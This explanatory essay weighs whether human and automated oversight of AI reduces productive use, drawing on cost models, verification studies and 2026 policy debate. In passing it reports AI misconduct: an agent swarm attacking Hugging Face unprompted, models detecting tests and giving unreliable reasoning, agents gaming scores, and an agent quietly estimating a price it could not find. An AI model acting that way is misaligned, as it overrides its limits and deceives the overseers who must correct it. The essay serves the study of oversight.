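# Does Oversight Reduce the Productive Use of AI?

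## What is the dispute about oversight and productivity?

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch, judge and correct what an AI system does, before, during or after it acts. Developers do this when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests, programmers when they read machine-written code before using it, banks when they let software approve loans only up to a fixed sum, and governments when they make companies test a model before release. Oversight takes time and money. Critics think it wastes much of AI's potential benefit, while defenders think the errors and failures of unchecked AI do more damage than the checking does. The two sides often do not address each other's arguments, because they use different measures and count losses to different people over different periods.

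Capability is what an AI system can do when nothing restricts it. Productive use is the value people get from a capability after subtracting the effort of checking and correcting the work and the harm from failures. A model that drafts a contract in a minute has the same capability whether or not it invents a clause, but its productive use depends on how long a lawyer takes to find an invented clause and what happens if she misses it. Control is the part of oversight that acts directly on the system, through limits, permissions, stops and reversals. Governance is the rules, roles and procedures that determine who oversees an AI, how they do it, and who answers for the result. At the bank, the ceiling on loans is a control, and the policy that names a responsible executive is part of governance. An employee who reads a sample of last month's approvals is overseeing the system but not controlling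 it.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish oversight from control differently. They call the two together "supervision", which is roughly what most people in the public dispute mean by oversight. Control, such as a programmed limit, takes place before or during operation and uses technical or operational means to prevent failures. Oversight, such as a right to appeal an automated decision, takes place after the fact or at the level of management and policy. It detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid future ones. Some oversight is preventive, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, but it prevents a failure only if somebody then applies a control. The distinction also depends on what counts as part of the system. An inspector at the end of an automated production line can be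 seen as overseeing the machines or as part of a larger system that controls its own output.

This matters for productivity because the two kinds of measure have different drawbacks at different times. A rule that a person must approve each action delays every action, including the harmless ones. Review after the fact doesn't slow the work, but it lets failures happen, so its value depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a fraudulent payment, which banks can often reverse if they catch it in time. Nobody can undo the leak of a medical file. Manheim and Homewood also accept that some uses, arguably including a text-adventure game, may need neither kind of measure, but they warn that developers can easily claim that a use is harmless. They also describe people whom organisations put "in the loop" only to tick a box, and who are paid but prevent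 very little.

### The frontier between output and safety

Economists picture a trade-off as a frontier. On a graph with output on one axis and safety on the other, each point represents a way of organising the work. The frontier joins the points at which no available arrangement gives more of one without less of the other. An organisation inside the frontier can increase both until it reaches the frontier, where it must give up output to gain safety.

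Staff at a hypothetical insurer settle claims with an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human input. Without checks, they settle 1,000 claims a day, 20 of which contain a harmful error. If competent staff check every claim, they settle 600, 4 of which contain a harmful error. If no known arrangement beats either of these, both lie on the frontier, and the extra safety means settling 400 fewer claims a day.

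A rival insurer might send each claim through two departments, neither of which has the authority to change the result, and settle 500 claims with 8 errors. If it dropped the duplicate check and let one reviewer overrule the agent, it could settle 600 claims with 4 errors. Someone who studied only the rival would correctly report that better oversight raised both output and safety, while someone who studied only the first insurer would correctly report that oversight cut output by 40%.

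The frontier alone does not settle which point is best, because productive use depends on the cost of errors as well as on output. Suppose a settled claim is worth $10 and an error costs $300. The first insurer then nets $4,000 a day without checks and $4,800 with them, so oversight is worthwhile even though it reduces output. If an error costs only $100, the insurer nets $8,000 without checks and $5,600 with them, and would do better to leave the agent alone. It also matters who pays for the errors. If customers bear the $300 cost, the only effect of checks on the insurer's own books is the loss of income from 400 claims. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality.

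People who call the trade-off "false" can mean three different things. They may mean that an organisation can add safety without losing any output. They may mean that good design prevents the loss, either because the organisation is not yet getting as much safety and output as its current methods allow, or because a new technique, such as an automatic test that replaces an hour of reading, makes more of both possible. Or they may mean that output falls this quarter, but fewer failures or more customers make up for the loss in later years.

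These claims need different proof. One well-measured loss is enough to refute a general claim that oversight never reduces productivity. Showing that a design prevents the loss requires comparing work before and after the design is introduced. Showing that later gains make up for the loss takes years of data, and anyone who argues this accepts that the trade-off is real today. A careful company might also lose its market to a less careful rival before those gains arrive.

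### Four positions in the public dispute

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asked AI companies to give up some speed in improving their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

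His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Training would continue, but companies would take time to make each model safe and let the evaluators confirm it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him, and 1,134 employees of AI labs had already asked the US government in July to build the means to pace development, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

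Amodei accepts slower gains in capability, but he expects that companies that slow down together need not lose commercial advantage and that the United States need not lose its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he added that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a governed pace for the most advanced models.

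Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, wants tighter limits on AI research. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said recent estimates suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development. He proposed cutting that to, for example, 10% and moving the rest to useful deployments, safety research and lower prices. This would raise the share available for everything else from about 50% to 90%. The measure could slow the growth of capability while increasing productive use of existing models, so its effect on productivity may differ between today's users and those of 2029.

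To show that oversight is worth the lost productivity, Amodei and Kokotajlo would need to establish how likely and how large the averted failures were, and what researchers would achieve with the extra time. Amodei addresses the last point. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He runs a lab, so his judgement is informed, but it is still a forecast. Kokotajlo proposes a test of whether the companies are slowing down at all. If they are, the trend lines of progress towards automated AI research at both companies should bend downwards. That would show that the companies had slowed down, but not what benefit had resulted.

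Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different objection to the proposal, about who should set the pace and who might profit from it. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, so his objection is not an argument against a slower pace.

President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown within days. On 13 September he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that the United States should keep its lead over China. According to Stanciuc, he said guardrails were possible but then called people who raise the subject "negative forces" warning of things that he said would not happen. A day later he claimed that the country needed only a smart president, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings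 from tech leaders*.

Yet on 29 September Trump signed a one-page voluntary accord on AI safety with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that the text provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. On the same day, Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the companies promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their tools from breaking into systems in unintended ways. Trump, then, objects to a slower pace and to demands for stronger regulation, but he seems content with audits that companies accept voluntarily.

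Matthew Petti's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes a different argument against restriction. Petti fears that rules written in the name of safety will leave AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. He argues that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of knowledge about AI and of the tools to defend against its harmful uses. These are harms to openness and safety, so his argument would hold even if restrictions didn't affect output, and he doesn't measure lost output.

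Showing that oversight reduces productivity too much would require comparing firms under a rule with similar firms outside it over the same period, then subtracting the losses from failures in each group. The argument based on a race with China also needs evidence that the months lost to oversight would change who leads, and that the lead is worth more than preventing the failures oversight would have stopped. Trump describes the stakes of the race in his remarks but leaves both questions open.

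In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), Daniel Castro disputes that safety requires slower progress, though he supports serious spending on testing, monitoring, containment and security. He sees no empirical basis for putting a number on the chance of human extinction, such as the 10% that one Anthropic researcher had named. He argues that extinction would require an AI to become far more capable, acquire aims hostile to people, gain resources, escape detection and then defeat every remaining constraint. He adds that capable models can improve safety by searching for vulnerabilities, attacking safeguards in tests and helping researchers understand what goes on inside other models. In his view, a company that limits capability therefore also limits some of its defences.

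This argument holds only if better models strengthen defences at least as fast as they create hazards. Castro shows that they might, but Kokotajlo testified that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, because they increasingly detect when someone is testing them and their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Safety and capability researchers also use the same computers, so computing time used by one group is unavailable to the other, even if the discoveries later help both.

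Wray (2026) argues for a milder version of Castro's view in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*. He would leave intelligence unrestricted and limit what systems may do, where they may operate and how much autonomy they have. He cites a rise in documented AI incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, but people also used AI more in 2025, so those counts don't establish a failure rate. If an agent is valuable because it works alone overnight, limiting its autonomy directly reduces productive use, and the question is again whether the failures avoided outweigh that loss.

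The most optimistic position is that oversight raises productive use. Claudia Wilson, then a policy analyst at the Center for AI Policy, argued in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (2024) that testing AI before release would make people trust it, so businesses would use it more and productivity would rise. She compared AI to aviation and food, where customers buy because they expect somebody to have tested the product. She estimated that a high-quality set of safety tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of the $191 million that Google was thought to have spent on training its Gemini model.

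Wilson concludes that there is no trade-off between AI safety and American primacy. Her argument supports the weaker claim that the cost is small and later gains make up for it. The cost figures are from 2024, and they include the price of the tests but not the value of the weeks a finished model is held back awaiting results. Whether testing builds trust, and whether that trust increases adoption, is a separate empirical question. Establishing that link would require evidence that businesses adopted AI because of the tests, and not just because the models were getting better and cheaper.

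Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar case at the White House when the companies signed the accord. He said that trust and innovation do not conflict, because safety is how companies earn trust. Two weeks earlier he had opposed a slowdown, saying "Run as fast as you can" (quoted from the Guardian in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). The two statements are consistent if he means only safety work that does not slow development. In that case, his position is closer to Castro's than to that of anyone who wants firm limits.

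### Brakes and red flags

Supporters of oversight often compare it to a car's brakes, which let the driver go faster. In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer (2026), who works in cyber security, applies this comparison to tests before deployment, live monitoring and circuit breakers that halt a misbehaving system. He compares a human check on every AI decision before it takes effect to the man with a red flag who, under an 1865 British law, had to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. That law held cars to walking pace. Palmer would keep prior human review for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual.

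The comparison illustrates the claim but gives no reason to believe it. Brakes and flagmen both make cars safer, so to know which one a rule resembles, one must already know how the rule affects speed, which is the point in dispute. People classify the same rule differently. Palmer cites the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of data protection authorities, which regards human oversight as unlikely to be effective if a person can seek a remedy only after suffering the effects of a decision. In most cases, Palmer wants to drop the check made before a decision takes effect, which the Assembly considers the part of oversight that works.

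Brakes also have two advantages that a check on AI may lack. They have almost no effect on a car's speed until the driver presses them, whereas a reviewer spends time on good output as well as bad. A driver can also usually see what to brake for, while a reviewer may not notice an error.

The effect of oversight depends partly on who is harmed by errors. Brakes let a driver go faster because a driver without them would go slowly to avoid being hurt in a crash. A company whose errors mostly harm its customers has much less reason to hold back. It may already be using AI as much as it can, in which case oversight would reduce its output, even if it left everyone taken together better off. The argument for overseeing such a company is that the benefits justify the lost output. Oversight can increase productive use where people hold back because they can't check the AI's work, for instance where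 a hospital confines an AI to appointment letters because nobody can vouch for its reading of scans. One can distinguish these cases by looking at what people do with the AI before the check exists, and whether they give it more valuable work afterwards.

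## When is checking an AI's work worth the cost?

A check is worth its cost when the damage it prevents, averaged over many tasks, exceeds what the organisation spends on checking. This depends on six quantities: the share of tasks the AI gets wrong (the error rate, p), the share of those errors that a check detects (the catch rate, d), the loss from an error that nobody catches (L), the value of a correct task (v), the cost of repairing an error (r) and the cost of checking one task (c).

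A check changes the outcome only if the AI has made an error and the reviewer notices it, which happens in a share p × d of all tasks. The organisation then avoids the loss L and gets a correct task worth v, but pays r for the repair. It pays c for every check, including checks on work that was correct all along. Checking a task is therefore worthwhile when:

p × d × (L + v − r) > c

Suppose a freight company uses an AI to fill in 1,000 customs declarations, and the AI gets 4% of them wrong. A correct declaration is worth $100, and an uncaught error costs $1,500 in fines and delays. A reviewer costs $20 per declaration and catches 70% of errors, and each repair costs $50. Without checks, 960 correct declarations bring in $96,000 and 40 errors cost $60,000, so the company nets $36,000. If reviewers check everything, they catch 28 errors, and repairing those raises the number of correct declarations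 to 988, worth $98,800. The company pays $18,000 for the 12 remaining errors, $1,400 for repairs and $20,000 for checking, so it nets $59,400. The rule also favors checking, since an average check costs $20 and is worth 0.04 × 0.7 × $1,550, or $43.40.

The company can do better if it knows where the errors are likely to be. Say that 200 declarations for unusual goods contain 80% of the errors. Checking only those 200 nets $66,720. The error rate in the other 800 is 1%, so a check there is worth $10.85 on average but costs $20.

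| Policy | L = $1,500, d = 70% | L = $200, d = 70% | L = $1,500, d = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $36,000 | $88,000 | $36,000 |
| Check everything | $59,400 | $75,000 | $34,600 |
| Check the riskiest 200 | $66,720 | $89,600 | $46,880 |

If an error costs only $200, checking everything wastes $13,000. If errors are expensive but reviewers catch only 30% of them, checking everything is slightly worse than checking nothing. With the original figures, checking everything breaks even at an error rate of about 1.84% or a catch rate of about 32%.

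The rule leaves out false alarms. If reviewers rejected 5% of the correct declarations, and each false alarm cost $50, checking every declaration would net $2,400 less. An average loss is also misleading when one error in a thousand could bankrupt the company.

### What manufacturers learned about inspection

W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who advised manufacturers on quality, proposed a simpler version of this rule for parts arriving at a factory. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that the manufacturer divides the cost of inspecting a part by the cost of repairing a product that contains a defective one. It should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio, and no parts if the share is below it. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each integrated circuit, and a repair cost $30. Testing would break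 even if 1% of the circuits were defective, but only 0.015% were. The company was wasting almost $0.30 per circuit, or $17.76 on a television with 60 circuits.

Deming's rule is all-or-nothing because it treats the parts as interchangeable. It also requires a stable defect rate, so even a factory that follows the rule and inspects nothing has to sample enough parts to know that the rate hasn't changed. The error rate is harder to track with AI, since a new model version or an unfamiliar type of request can change it suddenly. Checks that managers intend to be temporary may also stay in place. When Papadakis, a specialist in inspection technology, analysed manufacturing cases in 1985, he found that full inspection had saved money where Deming's criterion called for it. In several cases, though, the factory had to keep inspecting for a long time because the process did not improve enough.

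The inputs to Deming's formula are also hard to measure. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the formula's logic but notes that most of the cost of letting a defect through is damage to the company's reputation, which is difficult to express as a number. He also explains why a short record without errors is weak evidence of a low error rate. If someone starts out thinking every error rate is equally likely and then sees n tasks without an error, Laplace's rule puts the chance of an error in the next task at 1/(n + 2). The freight company would need 53 clean declarations in a row before that estimate fell below its break-even rate.

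Targeted checking requires a signal that ranks tasks by risk, and the 80% in the example is an assumption. If reviewers picked 200 declarations at random, the company would net $40,680. Checking the 200 ranked riskiest beats checking everything only if they contain more than about 63% of the errors. If the signal were as good as assumed, the company could spend up to $7.32 per declaration producing it before checking everything became the better choice.

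*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* models this decision for an organisation that pays an AI provider by performance. The organisation gets a cheap, coarse signal about the work, then decides whether to buy a detailed evaluation. The paper shows how to calculate the best contract efficiently in some cases, but proves that in general even a good approximation is hard to compute. A real company would probably settle for a rough rule, such as checking every declaration above a certain value.

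### Cheap work and expensive verification

The checking rule takes costs as given. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model how those costs change as AI improves. They argue that computing power keeps making work cheaper to produce, while checking it still depends on scarce human time and experience.

In the core model, each task has a difficulty i between 0 and 1. Automating it costs i / K, where K combines computing power with the knowledge the AI can use. Firms automate a task once this cost falls below the human wage, w. Verifying the task costs w × t / S, where t is the time it takes to find out whether the result is good and S is the reviewer's experience. A compiler reports a programming error in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Firms verify a task if doing so costs less than B, the most they are willing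 to spend on verification.

These two thresholds divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone. Suppose people can afford to verify 40% of all tasks. If AI can cheaply do 50%, at least 10% of all tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. If AI improves until it can cheaply do 90%, and people can still afford to verify only 40%, that figure rises to at least 50%.

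Reviewers may also become worse at checking. In the model, people build experience through routine work and simulated practice, and lose it at a constant rate. If AI takes over half the routine work and nobody adds practice, experience eventually halves, and the cost to verify doubles if wages stay the same.

The model's treatment of time is open to question. In the model, a result that takes ten years to become clear costs ten times as much to verify as one that takes a year, even if the reviewer spends an hour on each. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that whoever vouches for the result remains liable throughout. But a good lawyer can find a flaw in a contract long before a court tests it, and the model allows for this only through S, the reviewer's experience. The model also leaves out the share of errors a reviewer catches, so a task is either affordable to verify or not.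 Catalini and colleagues don't calibrate the model with data, so we can't tell from it how large each zone is.

Its account of incentives needs fewer assumptions. A firm has little reason to check the AI's work when others pay for most of the damage, as with the insurer whose customers bear the cost of its errors. In the freight example, suppose the company bears only $75 of the $1,500 loss from an error and its customers bear the rest. Checking the riskiest 200 declarations would then lower the company's profit by $1,200, so it would sensibly check nothing, even though those checks would make the company and its customers together $30,720 better off.

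Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work looks productive until its faults emerge. Their examples include software that passes every test but contains a hidden vulnerability, and a tutoring system that keeps students happy by giving them the answers. They also think firms verify too little because some of the benefit, such as better tools and shared knowledge about failures, goes to others. They recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms pay for more of the damage and so make them willing to spend more on verification.

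*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) qualifies this conclusion. In its model, owners choose how much AI capacity to install and how intensively to verify it, and the cost of verification rises with the square of its intensity. More verification stops agents from diverting capacity to aims that merely score well. But owners do not necessarily verify too little. If there is no economy-wide risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. If there is such a risk, verification reduces it, but this benefit may or may not outweigh an effect on wages.

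The model supports moving a little money from AI capacity to verification, because this lowers the common risk while useful output stays roughly the same at first. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity. So a firm that spends a reasonable amount on checking may still be running more AI than it should.

### Does verification have to use human time?

Part of Catalini's claim is true by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass an automatic test, it counts in Catalini's model as ordinary work that machines can do, so only the checks that nobody has automated still count as human verification. How much of that checking remains is an empirical question. Catalini and colleagues point to protein structures and mathematical proofs as work that people can verify without understanding how the AI produced it.

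Automated verifiers can already do much of the checking. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested a system named Sauron, which judges an agent's work against a list of criteria and looks up the evidence for each one in the agent's record of actions and in the files or systems it changed. With the strongest model tested, 94% of Sauron's positive verdicts were right (precision), and it found 97% of the cases that deserved one (recall). It cost 23% less than the next best verifier. Another verifier, which saw only the agent's own response, did much worse whichever model it used. People still have to choose the criteria, but they can do that once for many tasks.

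Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI's work creates false confidence. If the AI that does the work and the AI that checks it have the same blind spots, the checker will miss the errors that matter. They represent this with a correlation penalty, a number "much greater than 1" that multiplies the rate at which AI systems depart from what people intended. They don't estimate its size.

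A model that checks AI work can miss errors it would make itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers accounted for how lenient each model was overall. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, so models may become less reliable checks on each other as AI improves.

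Other results suggest the penalty is moderate. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes of three leading models acting as verifiers. On average, their mistakes overlapped by only 16.1% in research tasks and 20.6% in coding. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and found a correlation of 0.25 between their errors.

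Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors. Both would miss 9% if their misses were independent, and 30% if they always missed the same errors. With a correlation of 0.25, both would miss about 14%, so the second checker would catch three quarters as many of the first's misses as an independent checker would. The loss may be larger when one model checks work that another has written, because the study used fixed claims. The study also found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation, but the models still missed some of the same errors. Agreement between two models is therefore not enough to show that both are right.

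An AI checker's usefulness also depends heavily on its instructions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested models on chains of reasoning with deliberately introduced errors. The checker caught 31% of omissions with a generic instruction and 79% with one based on a list of error types. In both cases it raised false alarms on 20% of the sound chains. With an instruction aimed at omissions, it caught 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%.

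Suppose the freight company used an AI with these catch rates to read every declaration, at $1 each. A human reviewer would then check the declarations it flagged and still catch 70% of the errors that reached her. With the generic instruction, the company would net about $44,400, compared with $59,400 if a human checked everything. With the list of error types, it would net about $64,800, and the reviewer would read about 224 declarations instead of 1,000. With the instruction aimed at omissions, it would net about $63,700, less than with the list, because the extra false alarms would cost more than the extra catches were worth.

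Human time therefore limits verification less than it does in Catalini's model, at least where people can write down what counts as correct and the checker can see the evidence. People still have to set the standard and inspect enough of the work themselves to find the errors that all the AI models share.

### Why rare errors make reviewers expensive

Human checks become harder to sustain as AI gets better. The Wharton School's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, both at the school. A reviewer whose AI rarely fails spends nearly all her effort on work that is already correct, so an employer has to pay more and more to keep her attentive. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational manager might delay adopting the better AI, let it work unchecked and accept the failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.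 A study described in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* offers some experimental support. Recruiters with better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of the result. In their model, an employer can't observe how hard a reviewer works, so it pays her according to whether the final output is correct. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 tasks, a reviewer who approves everything unread is still right 999 times, so effort affects her pay only in the remaining case. When pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Cutting the error rate from 4% to 1% therefore quadruples the minimum. Other pay formulas can slow this growth, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy,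 the required pay still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

This matters most for rare, severe errors, because under the checking rule, rare errors that cost little aren't worth checking for anyway. For example, if an error happens once in 1,000 tasks and costs $100,000, a check that catches it 70% of the time is worth about $70, well above a cost of $20. But if the cost of attentive checking rose in inverse proportion to the error rate, from $20 at a 4% error rate, it would reach $800, far more than the check is worth.

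As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in a small share of tasks and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. Her reward for checking carefully then depends on how often the employer plants errors and how large the bonus is, and no longer on how often the AI fails. In their simplest example, effort on a scale from 0 to 1 equals the share of tasks with planted errors multiplied by the value of the bonus to the reviewer. With errors planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus worth 14 units, effort is 0.7, however accurate the AI becomes.

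Planted errors have to look like the AI's real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. An employer can also use realistic planted errors to estimate d, the catch rate, which the checking rule requires and few employers are likely to know.

Wharton adds that oversight takes less work when people can predict which tasks an AI does well and which it does badly, because they know what to check. By this reasoning, an AI with predictable errors could be more productive than one that fails at random, even if its average error rate is slightly higher.

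Reviewers need practice as well as attention. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models what share of cases people must handle themselves to maintain their skill. In the basic version of the model, they learn only from cases in which the AI fails. If they learn from those cases as fast as they forget when they rely on the AI, they must handle 91% of cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time. When it fails 4% of the time, they must handle 96%, which would wipe out most of the time saved.

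These figures depend on the assumption that checking correct work teaches people nothing. If it taught them half as much as diagnosing a failure, the 96% would fall to about 66%. That is still high, and the required share would still rise as the AI improved.

### Letting the agent decide when to ask

Another way to save human attention is to have the agent ask for help when it needs it. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a game between an agent and a human overseer. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the agent's action or shut it down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the agent's proposed action goes ahead.

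Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, the human can't be worse off whenever the agent benefits from acting instead of asking. First, a single shared quantity must track any gain that the agent or the human makes by changing their own behaviour. Second, the human must not benefit merely from being asked. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. As Overman and Bayati acknowledge, the guarantee then follows almost automatically, because anything good for the agent is by definition good for the human. If the agent's and the human's values can differ by up to some amount, the human is sure to gain only when the agent prefers acting by more than twice that amount.

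The researchers first tried the idea on a simple map, adding lava after an agent had learned efficient routes. The penalty was 50 points for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Ignoring effects on later steps, intervention was worthwhile if it prevented a violation more than 0.4% of the time, which is the checking rule with a perfect catch rate. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the players learned to intervene at about 28% of steps instead of half. The overseer needed no special skill because it only picked a safe move at random.

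A more realistic test used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operated tools such as email, payment services and smart locks, often with incomplete instructions. After training, the assistant asked for help in 99.4% of risky situations and only 3.9% of safe ones. The overseer checked in 99.8% of risky situations and 2.7% of safe ones. If a company could achieve these rates in practice, its checks would be targeted in the way that made the freight company's so profitable.

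The test was easier than real work, however. It used another language model in place of the human. The researchers had labelled the risky situations and set the penalties in advance, and intervening at a risky step always led to a safe outcome. Workplaces rarely provide such labels, and human reviewers miss problems.

The design also has no way to stop an agent that wrongly thinks a step is safe, or that prefers not to ask. Overman and Bayati deliberately left this out to study when an agent would defer voluntarily. A company that relied on its agents to ask would still need to inspect a random sample of the steps they took without asking.

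## Do people catch errors when they oversee an AI?

In three experiments published in 2026, people overseeing AI agents caught between 14% and 54% of the errors that researchers put in front of them. They did worst when an agent kept interrupting them to ask for permission. They were also often confident about work that was wrong.

### Errors that pass the automatic checks

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short Python programs with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a visible defect and one with a silent defect. The visible defect made automatic checks fail, and a comment beside the failed checks pointed to the problem. Programs with a silent defect passed the checks. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting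 them. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. There is no comparable rate for visible defects, because nobody could move on until the checks passed. Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

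Most of them had checked something. But in 29 of the 43 misses, they had run only the compulsory checks or generic ones, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they tested for a plausible problem but not the actual defect. In five more, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it, and in the last four they saw the defect but failed to fix it. Catching the billing error by testing required someone to think of entering a charge with an equal refund, and to know that the total should be zero. Additional generic checks would have caught few of these defects.

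Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. The share of silent defects fixed rose with self-described programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

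The 39% figure is specific to these tasks. Participants caught the billing defect 75% of the time, but only one in 12 noticed that a scheduling program merged two classes when one began as the other ended. One participant admitted putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, so people might do better on work they care about. But reviewers become less attentive as errors become rarer, and two-thirds of the programs in the experiment were defective, so people might do worse where defects are less common.

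### A faster check that is no more accurate

Agents usually leave a log of what they did, and a clearer log might help people find mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this, each with 12 people. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its steps alongside screenshots.

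In the first study, participants used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the log. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks, but participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can carry out a step wrongly even when the sequence of steps is sensible.

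For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked a list of requirements and assumptions to the full log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. Participants took 230 seconds to correctly reject an answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful effect. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old.

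The new display made checking quicker, but the published figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. So the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. A real improvement could have gone undetected because the sample was small and many participants looked up the answer themselves in a browser, which would have helped them equally with both displays.

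### How approval fatigue arises

A person can approve each action before an agent takes it, instead of checking the finished work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough requests.

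*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), explains how this happens. The person approving the agent's actions is usually also the one who wants the task finished. To judge a request properly, she has to remember the agent's plan, what it has already done and what each tool can affect, while the agent generates new material faster than she can read it. Most requests are harmless, so approving them becomes a habit. The paper cites psychology research finding that people make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and don't easily switch to slow, careful reasoning in the middle of a task.

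Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the researchers were studying. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

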